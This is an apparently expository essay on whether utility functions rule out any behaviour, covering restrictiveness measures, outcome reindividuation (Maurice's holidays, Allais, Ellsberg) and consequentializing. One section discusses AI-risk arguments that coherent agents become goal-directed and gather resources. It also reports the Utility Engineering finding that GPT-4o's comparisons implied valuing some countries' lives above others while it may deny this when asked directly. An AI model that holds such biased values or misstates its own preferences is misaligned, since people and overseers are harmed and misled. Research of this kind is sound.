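restrictiveness = (average error of the model's best fit) / (average error of the baseline)

A model that can fit anything scores 0, and a model that does no better than the baseline scores 1. The model of ordered numbers scores about 0.30 and the chessboard 0.02. A second measure, completeness, is the share of the achievable improvement over the baseline that the model delivers on real data. A good model scores high on both because it rules out most of what people might have done and fits what they did.

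Fudenberg and colleagues applied the two measures to 179 people's valuations of 25 lotteries. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities as well as valuing money on a curved scale, was 95% complete. But its restrictiveness was only 0.28, meaning it would also have fitted most invented valuations that stayed within the range of the prizes and gave better lotteries higher values. Disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to outcomes worse than what the lottery is worth to them, was more restrictive at 0.47 but only 27% complete. In the paper's 2020 preprint, a one-parameter version of expected utility theory had a restrictiveness of 0.81 and a completeness of 18%. It ruled out far more than prospect theory did, including much of how people actually behave.

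A short formula can be very permissive, as prospect theory is here with only three adjustable parameters. A lookup table is the most permissive case, with a restrictiveness of 0.

Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, shows that a theory's content can also come from prior knowledge of its parameter values. Economists who use prospect theory, for example, have a rough idea from earlier studies of which values to expect. Einsiedler therefore tested theories by drawing parameters from the range supported by the literature instead of fitting them to the data. The formulas alone excluded little conceivable behavior, but the literature's parameter values excluded most of what the formulas allowed. Tested this way, prospect theory kept 66% of its fitted completeness, expected utility theory kept 85%, and disappointment aversion kept only 3%.

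A modeler could make a context-conditioned utility function testable in the same way, by committing to some of its numbers before seeing the choices. For example, she could say in advance that leaving the last of anything has higher utility than taking it at every dinner among acquaintances. She would then be wrong if the person she is modeling took the last apple at the next such dinner, whereas no choice could prove her wrong if she filled in the numbers after each dinner.

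### Utilities over whole histories

Dewey (2011), in *Learning what to value*, extends indexing to the agent's entire history of observations and actions. Dewey shows that agents that maximize a utility defined on this history have no characteristic behavior in common, because every agent is one of them. As in the indexing proof, the utility function is built from the agent's own choices. A history gets 1 if each action in it is the one the agent would have taken, and 0 otherwise. A single deviation reduces the utility to 0 permanently, so the agent can't deviate now to gain more later.

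The context here is the whole past. Suppose someone picks X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. If the options are just X, Y and Z, her choices are circular. But if each option includes its history, the Y she turned down on Monday is a different option from the Y she picked on Tuesday, and her choices are not circular. Since no past occurs twice, she never faces the same option twice, so no behavior could reveal an inconsistency.

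Shah used the same construction in 2018 against an argument about AI risk. In AI Impacts' reconstruction, the argument starts from the coherence theorems, according to which an agent does best by its own standards if it maximizes expected utility. The conclusion is that advanced AI systems will tend to be goal-directed, meaning roughly that they will steer toward certain outcomes across many situations and gather resources on the way. Shah objected that a robot that only twitches is also a utility maximizer, so maximizing utility doesn't imply being goal-directed or dangerous.

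He did not conclude that advanced AI will be safe or lack goals. He thought there were good reasons to expect goal-directed systems, such as people's wish to build them, but he regarded these reasons as facts about people rather than consequences of a theorem. He also expected a system with an explicit utility function to usually be goal-directed, since a function that someone can write down has to be fairly simple. He still saw a use for the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which determines how an agent with consistent preferences over outcomes should weigh the chances when it is unsure which outcome will occur.

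### Pressure toward coherence

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay, accepts that every behavior maximizes some utility function but argues that coherence can still matter to behavior. Coherence could make some behaviors more likely without ruling any out. It also applies to an agent's preferences and behavior together, so an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that fits its behavior. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once the quarrel is over.

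In Grace's example of an AI system, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 and can't attend the morning classes the assistant upgraded for. An observer could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it wants both a good membership and to save money, and weighs the two differently at each step, it has a reason to change. Grace expects such changes to reduce waste while leaving an agent's aims much the same, which on average makes it more goal-directed. An agent that wavers between valuing a red ball at ten blue balls and at fifteen would be more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting a precise sequence of trades.

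This pressure doesn't necessarily remove context-dependence. Grace mentions an agent that consistently values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. The agent is coherent, so it faces no obvious internal pressure to change, though its makers may want to change it if their own valuation is the same all week. Similarly, if the dinner guest means to leave the last apple but take one when there are two, her preferences don't conflict, so she has no such pressure to change her manners.

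The size of the effect is uncertain. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), an agent corrects itself without outside help only if it can detect the incoherence, stands to lose enough to make fixing it a priority, is moved by that loss to become coherent, and can alter its own preferences. Grace notes that humans have remained incoherent for hundreds of thousands of years. The forum essay *Value systematization* proposes another route to coherence, in which an agent learns to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. The guest's separate habit for each basket would become a rule about leaving something for others.

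Training might also discourage circular trading. If developers grade a system on later outcomes, it loses reward by trading in circles, so training tends to remove this behavior, even though the behavior maximizes some utility function over histories. This argument is better than one from the theorems alone, but it depends on the assumption that developers grade outcomes.

### Restricting the utility function

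Some critics of Shah's argument want utility to depend only on the state of the world at one time, not on the actions that led there. This restriction rules out some behavior. Someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple might pay a cent for each swap and end up with the apple she started with and three cents less. A utility function over histories could assign 1 to that sequence of trades. No utility function over what she owns is consistent with all three trades, because each would have to raise her utility, and she finishes with the same fruit and less money.

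Under this restriction, a utility function can still represent the guest's polite choices, as long as the snapshot includes the basket. Each state then records what she has and what remains. With one apple in the basket, she prefers (nothing, one left) to (an apple, none left). With two, she prefers (an apple, one left) to (nothing, two left). These are four different states, so her choices don't conflict.

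A utility function over bare states can't express some other values, such as honesty. If a salesperson could close the same deal by persuasion or by a lie that leaves no trace, both routes end in the same state and must get the same utility. Shah himself objected that utilities over snapshots can't capture everything people care about. A modeler can add a record of who said what to the state, but a complete record turns the state back into a history, and the utility function then rules nothing out. Many contextual values present this same choice between a function that excludes too much and one that excludes nothing.

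A second proposal is to allow any utility function but penalize longer ones. Ronny Fernandez develops a version of this in the forum essay *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, where a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behavior models it as an expected utility maximizer. A program that predicts the twitching robot can print "twitch" over and over. A program that models the world, works out the consequences of each possible twitch and assigns utility 1 to the actual ones would be longer and predict no better. A chess program is different, because someone predicting its next move does better to ask what would help it win than to compute the move from its code by hand. The choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant.

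This penalizes a lookup table. With ten baskets, the table uses ten bits to record whether the guest takes an apple at each one. Guessing her choices with no theory also takes ten bits, so the table saves nothing. The function with three labels allows four patterns, so identifying hers takes two bits, plus a fixed number to define the labels. The saving may be small or nil with ten baskets, but with a thousand, the table needs a thousand bits while the three-label function still needs only two plus the definitions. Methods that learn utilities from choices often rely on a similar preference for simplicity.

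Shah replied to Fernandez that the account proves too much if it is meant to show danger, because many people's best model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and they needn't fear that it will take over the world. He added that the account is compatible with his own view, because it bases the worry on goal-directedness, not utility maximization. Another commenter doubted that the account would help with a proposed AI system. Finding out whether a utility maximizer is the best model of the system requires working out what the system will do, and by then you can check directly whether it will deceive people.

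*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, measures how goal-directed an agent is by how well a utility function predicts its choices. Given a candidate utility function, they predict that the agent will choose options with higher expected utility more often, and they fit the strength of this tendency to the agent. The more this prediction improves on treating all options as equally likely, the more goal-directed the agent is toward that utility. Suppose a guest faces a series of choices between a polite act and a rude one, and the candidate utility is 1 for the polite act and 0 for the rude one. If she is always polite, the utility function improves the prediction by one bit per choice. If she is polite 80% of the time, the gain is about 0.28 bits, and if she chooses by tossing a coin, it is zero.

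The measure can therefore reject a particular utility function. But if the candidates include every function of act and context, one of them will score the full bit per choice for any guest who always does the same thing in the same context, including the one who takes apples only from even baskets. A full score then shows only that the guest is predictable, which isn't enough to show that she has manners.

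### A fit that could have failed

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested a restrictive utility function on language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders and repeated the questions, which gave them a probability for each preference.

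They then fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The predicted probability that the language model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are equal the probability is one half, and if they differ by one unit and each variance is 0.5 it is about 84%. Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the fitted model has only 1,000 numbers to explain them with. It also can't represent a circle. If it predicts that the language model usually prefers x to y and y to z, it must predict that it usually prefers x to z.

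The language models might well have failed this test. Three outcomes form three pairs, which allow eight patterns of preference, two of them circular. A model that answered at random would therefore produce circular preferences a quarter of the time. In the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested, the rate was below 1%. They also used the fitted utilities to predict preferences they had left out of the fitting, and the accuracy rose steadily with the size of the language model. This is good evidence that a single ranking describes most of the larger models' answers to such questions. A context-conditioned utility function fitted after the fact could not have provided that evidence.

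Two further tests went beyond pairs of outcomes. One compared the utility of a gamble with the average utility of its possible results, and the gap was smaller in larger models. The other used open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60% of the time. The fitted utilities can therefore help predict answers to a different kind of question, but the predictions are often wrong.

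The design makes some failures hard to see. If a language model always picks the first option, averaging its answers over both orders of the options makes it look indifferent between them. A model that is torn, like Sartre's student, has no way to report it. The way a question is asked can also change the answer. The comparisons implied that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in some countries far above lives in others, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such a preference if asked directly.

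The outcomes also came without speakers, roles or norms, and always in pairs. Sen's guest could pass a test of this kind perfectly. She takes nothing when the choice is between nothing and either apple, and she picks the first apple when she has to choose between the two. These choices are not cyclic, and a utility function that ranks nothing above both apples fits them all. But that function predicts that she will take nothing from the two-apple basket, and she actually takes an apple.

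## Deciding which differences of context may count

If a modeler may count one option as two whenever the context differs, she can make any choices consistent. The obvious fix is to let her do this only when the difference matters. The last apple and an apple with others left would then be different options, while an apple on Tuesday and an apple on Wednesday would be the same one. Philosophers have looked for a rule for deciding which differences matter, mostly in response to an example of Broome's.

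### Maurice's holidays

Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because he thinks it cowardly to turn down the mountains for his own sofa. Turning them down for Rome seems to him cultured, not cowardly. With H for home, R for Rome, M for mountaineering and ≻ for "he prefers", his preferences run in a circle:

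H ≻ R ≻ M ≻ H

No utility function over H, R and M fits them. Now split home in two. Let Hr be staying home when the alternative is Rome, and Hm staying home when the alternative is mountaineering. His preferences become

Hr ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hm

and the utilities 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent them.

Splitting outcomes by their alternatives looks harmless in Maurice's case because he has a sensible explanation, but Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that it works on any circle of preferences, sensible or not. One of his examples is Herb, an investor who wants only a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer. Splitting Fiat by its alternative makes Herb as consistent as Maurice.

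With three options, splitting one of them in two is enough to stop transitivity from ruling out any pattern of preference. Before the split, it rules out two of the eight possible patterns, the circular ones. Once home is split into Hr and Hm, the pairs Maurice can face are Hr and R, R and M, and M and Hm. These pairs form a chain instead of a triangle, so each of the eight patterns fits some ranking of the four options.

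Transitivity still has implications, but only for pairs of options that Maurice could never choose between. He prefers Hr to R and R to M, so transitivity requires him to prefer Hr to M. He can never face that choice, because staying home is Hm whenever mountaineering is the alternative. Broome calls a preference practical if the person could face a choice between the two options. The four options form six pairs, of which three are practical, and transitivity adds preferences only about the other three.

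### Broome's rule

Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) uses this result against a view of rationality named after David Hume. A Humean, as Broome defines the term, believes that no single preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A moderate Humean adds that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If anyone can remove such a circle by treating one option in two contexts as two different options, the added condition rules out no practical preferences. Broome concluded that the moderate Humean must either accept every pattern of preferences or stop being a Humean.

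His own solution, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. In another version of the rule, the modeler may split as she likes, but the person must be indifferent between the halves unless a justifier separates them. Broome regards the two versions as essentially the same, and they have the same effect on the numbers. Without a justifier, u(Hr) must equal u(Hm). But Maurice's choices require

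u(Hr) > u(R) > u(M) > u(Hm)

and no numbers satisfy both conditions. Transitivity once again rules out two of the eight patterns.

Whether Maurice has a justifier depends on whether staying home would really be cowardly, and whether the cowardice would make staying home worse. Commentators disagree about how the rule applies to him. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes the rule to imply that Hr and Hm are the same outcome. Filipović takes Broome to accept that they are different outcomes if the cowardice is real.

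The rule is even harder to apply to a variant in which Maurice isn't worried about cowardice but expects that, if he turned down the mountains, he would spend the evening watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. Filipović suspects that Broome would refuse this split but isn't sure. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred isn't one, and Broome would need a list of the feelings that count. If it isn't a justifier, Maurice may reasonably ask why he should ignore something that matters to him.

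This bears on the reply that some utility function fits any value. Under Broome's rule, a utility function for politeness does rule out some behavior, but only because someone has already decided which differences between situations matter to politeness. Critics say utility functions leave out this kind of judgment, and the modeler can't get it from the function because she needs it to write the function. The judgment also depends on context. What people regard as cowardly varies between cultures, so, as Filipović notes, one person could be rational in one place while another with the same preferences and reasoning is irrational elsewhere.

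Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, point out that "rational" is ambiguous here too. In a narrow sense, a preference is rational if it fits the person's other aims, so the guest's wish to be polite is enough to distinguish the last apple from the others. In a broader sense, we must also ask whether politeness was appropriate at that dinner, and perhaps what justifies politeness as an institution. They think decision theory should keep to the narrow sense.

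### Letting the person decide

The philosopher James Dreier wanted a rule that a Humean could accept. His *Rational preference* (1996) defends decision theory as an account of practical rationality. He objects to Broome's rule because a preference that would make sense of someone's choices may not be one she has. For example, a guest who left the last apple because she was distracted wasn't being polite, even though politeness would explain what she did. On Dreier's view, two outcomes differ if the person actually prefers one to the other.

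His test uses the preferences that transitivity still restricts. Maurice can't choose between Hr and M, but he can imagine staying home without the cowardice and compare that with mountaineering. His preferences are consistent if he would then rather stay home, and inconsistent if he would still rather go mountaineering. They are also not rational if he hadn't noticed the circle, or had noticed it but didn't care about the relation between the two options.

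Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves the city. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed home, she gets homesick. She would never prefer home to the mountains, so she fails Maurice's test, although her choices make as much sense as his.

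Dreier could answer that Mauricette should split Rome, not home, into two options. She would rank Rome without homesickness first and Rome with homesickness last, and she passes the test for that split. Mamou anticipates this kind of answer and replies that people would then have to check all their imaginary preferences before calling themselves rational. If each of ten options is split according to the alternative it is paired with, there are 90 finer options and 4,005 pairs of them, and only 45 of those pairs are choices anyone could face. But a modeler who already has a reason in mind, such as homesickness, can test only that split.

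Herb is the harder case for Dreier. Filipović argues that Herb passes Dreier's test, because Fiat shares offered next to Renault don't bother him and he can sincerely prefer them to Volkswagen. Filipović traces the problem to a double evaluation, in which Herb's feelings determine both which options count as different and how he ranks them, so the two evaluations are unlikely to conflict. Dreier's test can expose a made-up reason, but it can't rule out a silly reason that someone sincerely holds.

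Philip Pettit separates outcomes by the properties a person wants or wants to avoid. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this is a separate rule, because those properties are her reasons for her preferences. Of the three approaches, they favor Dreier's, and would fall back on Broome's when it is impractical to find out what the person thinks. They also divide Dreier's question in two, because a guest might recognize that taking the last apple differs from taking another but not care. Asking her would settle both points, but it is less useful if the modeler draws distinctions she has never thought of.

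### Leaving the choice of description outside the theory

Mamou defends the moderate Humean by arguing that someone else must solve the problem. Decision theorists test for consistency only after assuming that their description of a choice includes everything the person cares about. If Maurice cares about cowardice, the description with three options was wrong and his preferences aren't circular. If he doesn't, that description was right and he is irrational. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete, and transitivity doesn't determine which one is.

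Mamou illustrates the assumption with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Most people prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same options are described in terms of deaths, most prefer a one-third chance that nobody dies to the certainty that 400 die. We can call these people inconsistent only if we assume that "200 saved" and "400 dead" are the same outcome to them.

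Mamou concludes that choosing the description belongs to a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet worked out. This may save the Humean view, but it doesn't help modelers, who need a description now. Filipović observes that a complete description of what matters to Herb would include his hatred of Fiat next to Volkswagen.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects all such rules. In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, he imagines someone who prefers x to y although rationality requires indifference. She chooses x and would pay to get it. Under Broome's rule, her utility function must give x and y the same number, so she fails to maximize her utility when she pays for x. Schwarz thinks her preference is irrational rather than her choice, which is exactly right given what she desires.

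Schwarz accepts that without restrictions the theory fits any behavior. He thinks it should, because for any behavior we can imagine someone whose only goal is to behave that way. In his view, philosophers and economists disagree about redescription largely because they mean different things by "utility". Economists define it over material goods because they want to predict what people will buy, while philosophers let it cover everything a person cares about because they want a general account of how to act on one's goals and beliefs. If Schwarz wanted predictions, he would try to restrict the utility function and keep the rule of maximizing expected utility.

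For Maurice, that restriction would require u(Hr) = u(Hm), which excludes the same two patterns as treating home as one option. A modeler who follows Schwarz's suggestion therefore still has to decide which numbers must be equal. Schwarz's general theory avoids that decision, but only because it fits any manners.

Filipović instead gives up the fine splits. He would describe options as things a person can choose or exchange whatever the alternatives were, so home counts as a single option. Maurice's preferences are then really circular, and Filipović accepts that circular preferences can be rational in some settings.

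Part of his case concerns money pumps, circles of trades that lose money, like the one with the apple, the pear and the quince. Suppose Maurice has a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to exchange it for Rome, and a little more to stay home instead. Someone then offers him the mountains again, and he pays a third time because he would feel cowardly refusing. His preferences are transitive if staying home after refusing the mountains counts as a separate option, yet he still loses money. Broome compares this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, since the last offer changes what staying home means. Filipović replies that the trader needs no trickery or secret knowledge. A person can also avoid the pump without transitive preferences, by accepting the first option that is good enough. But if staying home counts as one option whether or not he has refused the mountains,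 no single utility function fits Maurice, so describing options this coarsely means giving up the claim that a utility function fits every value.

### Baccelli and Mongin's test

Baccelli and Mongin think that rules for splitting outcomes, good or bad, miss three other faults:

- *Triviality*: a redescription usually rescues a condition only by making it inapplicable, as splitting the apples did with contraction consistency, and a good reason for the split doesn't change that. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, distinguish this from the more familiar complaint that a modeler can bring in any difference she likes.
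- *Incompleteness*: modelers often relabel the outcomes that cause trouble and leave similar ones alone.
- *Insularity*: modelers explain one puzzle by politeness or regret without using the theories that others have built about those motives.

Their remedy is "theoretical expansion", in which the modeler replaces the label with a worked-out theory of the motive, then checks whether the theory yields the puzzling choices and still keeps the condition. Ideally, the condition and some of the person's choices would together imply the rest.

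For Sen's politeness example, Baccelli and Mongin use Bossert and Suzumura's theory of norms, which removes the forbidden options from each menu, and restate contraction consistency for the options that remain. Someone who chooses y from a large menu must still choose it from a smaller one if the norm permits y there. The norm forbids the guest from taking the only apple in the basket, so the restated condition doesn't apply to that apple. They consider the theory complete and think it connects the example to other work on choice, but find that it preserves the condition only trivially. They reach the same verdict on Sen's tea invitation, using a theory of Bossert's in which the guest at first doesn't know what kind of house she would be visiting.

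They are harsher about a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of 100 numbered balls, with prizes in millions of francs. She chooses first between A1 and B1, then between A2 and B2.

| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B1 | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| A2 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B2 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Within each pair, balls 12 to 100 give the same prize whichever lottery she picks, and without them the two pairs are identical. An expected utility maximizer therefore chooses A both times or B both times, depending on whether 0.11u(100) is more or less than 0.10u(500) + 0.01u(0). The rule that shared prizes shouldn't affect the choice is Savage's sure-thing principle. Allais thought it reasonable to take the certain 100 million in the first pair and B2 in the second.

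The usual redescription changes the 0 in B1 to "0 with regret", because the chooser could have had 100 million for certain. B1 and B2 then have different outcomes on ball 11, so the principle no longer applies. But the redescription is incomplete, since someone who chose A1 and drew ball 7 would regret missing 500 million.

In a full theory of regret, she compares the two lotteries ball by ball and picks the one whose largest possible regret is smaller. The regrets are the same in both pairs, so she chooses A twice or B twice, which keeps the principle but doesn't produce Allais's choices.

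With disappointment, she instead compares her prize with what she expected from her own lottery. B1 is worth 139 million on average and B2 only 50 million, so winning nothing hurts more after B1. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that this produces Allais's choices. Their calculation, which ranks lotteries by their worst results, doesn't produce them, because A2's worst result is only 11 million below its average and so beats B2's worst result. Averaging over the results can produce them. If utility is the prize in millions minus 1.09 for each million of shortfall, A1 averages 100 against 99.65 for B1, while A2 averages 0.33 against 0.95 for B2. But the value of a prize on one ball then depends on the prizes on the others, which violates the sure-thing principle. Each theory they try either keeps this principle or explains the choices, but none does both.

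Mongin and Baccelli have a further objection to the label, based on a two-stage draw. She has an 11% chance of reaching the second stage. If she chose A, she then gets 100 million. If she chose B, she gets a gamble with ten chances in eleven of winning 500 million and one of winning nothing. If she loses that gamble, she has missed 500 million in either pair, so calling only one of the losses disappointing seems arbitrary. Mongin and Baccelli would put such feelings into the way a person evaluates outcomes and leave the outcomes as they are.

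Baccelli and Mongin give their most favorable verdict on a puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds one red ball and two others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the opposite.

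The redescription separates two kinds of uncertainty, about what the urn contains and about which ball comes out. Number the balls, with ball 1 red. The other two can be black-black, black-yellow, yellow-black or yellow-yellow, and the chances of winning are:

| Bet | Black-black | Black-yellow | Yellow-black | Yellow-yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
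| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If the four urns are equally likely, red and black have the same average chance of winning, and so do "black or yellow" and "red or yellow". But suppose the bettor dislikes not knowing her chances, and scores each urn by the square root of the chance before averaging. Red then scores 0.58 against 0.49 for black, and "black or yellow" scores 0.82 against 0.80 for "red or yellow", so she makes both of Ellsberg's choices. This analysis is complete and belongs to an established family of theories. But the modeler has split the states of the world and left the outcomes, which are sums of money, unchanged. The modeler has also revised the theory she set out to protect, because expected utility now holds for each kind of uncertainty separately but not for the two together.

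### A checklist for splits

These arguments and Neumann's ban on labels such as "the polite piece" suggest five questions to ask before splitting an option. The table applies them to the last apple and to a guest who takes the last apple only on Tuesdays.

| Question | Last apple or one of several | Tuesday or another day |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone identify the difference without already knowing the verdict? | Yes, by counting the apples | Yes, from a calendar |
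| Is there a reason to care about it? | Yes, taking the last apple leaves none for the others | None that concerns manners |
| Does this person care about it? | Ask if she would take it once everyone else had declined | Ask what is special about Tuesdays |
| Has the modeler applied it everywhere it occurs? | She should include the last pear and the last slice of cake | She should include other food on Tuesdays |
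| Does it predict choices she hasn't seen? | Yes, at the next basket | Yes, next Tuesday |

Both splits pass the first, fourth and fifth questions. The Tuesday split is easy to identify, the modeler can apply it consistently, and it makes predictions that could turn out false. If the guest has strong feelings about Tuesdays, it also passes the third question. A modeler who only wants to predict this guest should then accept it. One who wants to represent politeness should reject it, but only the second question gives her a reason to, and she can't answer that question without knowing something about manners.

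Someone writing a utility function can't rule that the day of the week never counts as a relevant difference. A host who serves steak to observant Catholics on a Friday in Lent is inconsiderate, but he wouldn't have been if he had served it on the Thursday before.

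## Checking whether the reasons survive the rewriting

A utility function can rank steak below fish for Catholic guests on a Friday in Lent without recording why steak would be inconsiderate. Moral philosophers have argued about whether this kind of omission matters in "consequentializing", which means rewriting a moral theory as a ranking of outcomes. The rewritten theory permits an act exactly when no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. The rewriting succeeds if both versions permit the same acts in every case.

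### A rule against lying

Ann could keep Ben and Carl from telling one lie each by telling one herself, but she follows a rule that forbids lying even to prevent more lies by others. A ranking that deducts a point for every lie places lying above not lying here, because it results in one lie instead of two.

*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) quotes Dreier's recipe for such cases, which is to take the features of an act that the theory treats as relevant and "build them into the consequences". Ann's outcome then includes the fact that she lied, and the ranking can penalize her lies alone. But suppose a lie now would spare her from telling two lies next week. The rule still forbids it, while a ranking that counts all her lies recommends it. Only a penalty specific to her lying now gives the right verdict in both cases.

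| | Every lie counts | Ann's lies count | Only a lie by Ann now counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann lies, so Ben and Carl don't | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ann is truthful, and Ben and Carl lie | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann lies now and not next week | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Ann is truthful now and lies twice next week | −2 | −2 | 0 |

In the last column, the person choosing ranks "I lie now" as the worst outcome at the moment of choice. Ann's ranking today therefore differs from Ben's, and from her own next week, so the utility is context-conditioned, with the person and the time as the context. If money or suffering also counts, the penalty for lying has to outweigh any amount of it. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder describes this as infinite disvalue. The utility could also be a pair of numbers, as it was for the doctor who would accept no risk of betraying a patient.

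### Why philosophers rewrite theories

Douglas Portmore argued in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that any plausible theory can be rewritten this way. He wants to keep what he finds compelling in utilitarianism, roughly that it is never wrong to bring about the best outcome, without approving of killing an innocent person for a small gain in total pleasure. Portmore takes "best" to mean the outcome the agent has most reason to want. It can't mean best for the world here, since two lies are presumably worse for the world than one. He explains rankings like Ann's by saying that people have a special responsibility for their own acts.

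Dreier, by contrast, thinks a theory and its rewritten version are the same view in two notations, as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Suppose one philosopher says that equality makes an outcome good, and another says that it makes acts right without making their outcomes good. If equality has the same influence on what each tells people to do, Dreier sees no disagreement between them.

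Schroeder points out that these two defenses conflict. Portmore thinks the rewritten theory is more attractive than the original, which can't be true if, as Dreier holds, they are the same theory.

They also need different methods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes. Dreier can derive the ranking from the verdicts by placing every permissible act above every impermissible alternative. This is how a modeler fills in a lookup table, and the ranking will match the verdicts unless the theory's comparisons have the wrong structure, for example because they run in a circle. Portmore starts with separate judgments about which outcomes a person ought to prefer, and adjusts these and the verdicts until they agree. Someone might judge that a mother ought to turn her daughter in to the police, and also that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't.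 Portmore's method requires giving up one of these judgments. Because his ranking can fail to fit a theory's verdicts, a good fit is more informative.

Mark Colyvan, Damian Cox and Katie Steele have a practical motive. They want to apply decision theory to duties when people are unsure what their acts will lead to. They ask, for instance, how someone who believes in duties would rank an act that is equally likely to fulfill an obligation or to be morally neutral. Schroeder answers that a follower of Kant may reject the question. If obligations concern the principle a person acts on, her act either fulfills the obligation or doesn't, and there is no probability to weigh. The rewriting can thus create questions that make no sense in the original theory.

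### Theories that resist

Brown denies that every theory can be rewritten. He represents a theory by the outcomes it permits each person to choose from each menu, and proves that a single complete ranking fits those verdicts exactly when they meet three conditions:

- *Agent neutrality*: everyone who faces the same menu may choose the same outcomes.
- *No moral dilemmas*: every menu includes at least one permissible outcome.
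- *Dominance*: if x is right and y wrong on one menu, y is wrong on every menu that includes x.

Ann's rule violates agent neutrality. Suppose that in one outcome Ann lies and Ben doesn't, and in another he lies and she doesn't. Whichever of them has to choose between these outcomes must choose the one in which the other person lies.

The obvious fix is to rank pairs of an outcome and a person, so that Ann's lying is bad relative to Ann. Brown objects that if one such ranking fits the verdicts, many do. No verdict determines whether a lie by Ann is worse relative to Ann than a lie by Ben is relative to Ben, just as the dinner guest's choices did not determine a common unit for her two baskets. Brown insists on exactly one ranking because he takes "maximize the good" to refer to one thing that everyone ought to maximize. A modeler who only wants numbers that reproduce Ann's verdicts can use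 any ranking that fits them, so the objection isn't fatal for her. But she can't claim to have found a single scale for comparing different people's lies.

Dilemmas are a harder limit, because a utility function always ranks some option on a finite menu highest and so has to permit something. Suppose that lying and breaking a promise are both absolutely wrong, and Ann is asked about a secret she promised to keep. If even silence would give the secret away, everything she can do is wrong. Dreier dismisses theories with such dilemmas as implausible. Martin Peterson proposes a circular ranking, in which every option ranks below another, but no assignment of numbers can represent one.

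Brown illustrates the failure of dominance with a theory that permits any outcome with at least 80% of the well-being of the best one available. If the outcomes are worth 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the 100 is right and the 80 is wrong. If a 60 replaces the 120, the threshold falls to 80 and both are right. The rule that Sen's dinner guest follows violates dominance in the same way, because adding a second apple makes it fine to take the first.

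Brown regards these limits as good news for consequentialism, since a doctrine that no theory could contradict would be empty. His proof concerns only verdicts. He defines consequentialism as the claim that right acts and best outcomes always go together, and leaves open whether either explains the other. So a theory can meet all three conditions and still lose its reasons when someone rewrites it.

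### Explanations that run backwards

If "I lie now" comes last in Ann's ranking because lying is wrong, then the verdict explains the ranking, and the ranking can't also explain the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross, who argued early in the twentieth century that if breaking a promise is bad, it is bad because it is wrong. The objection applies to any utility function that a modeler has filled in from verdicts, including the ones for the apple baskets.

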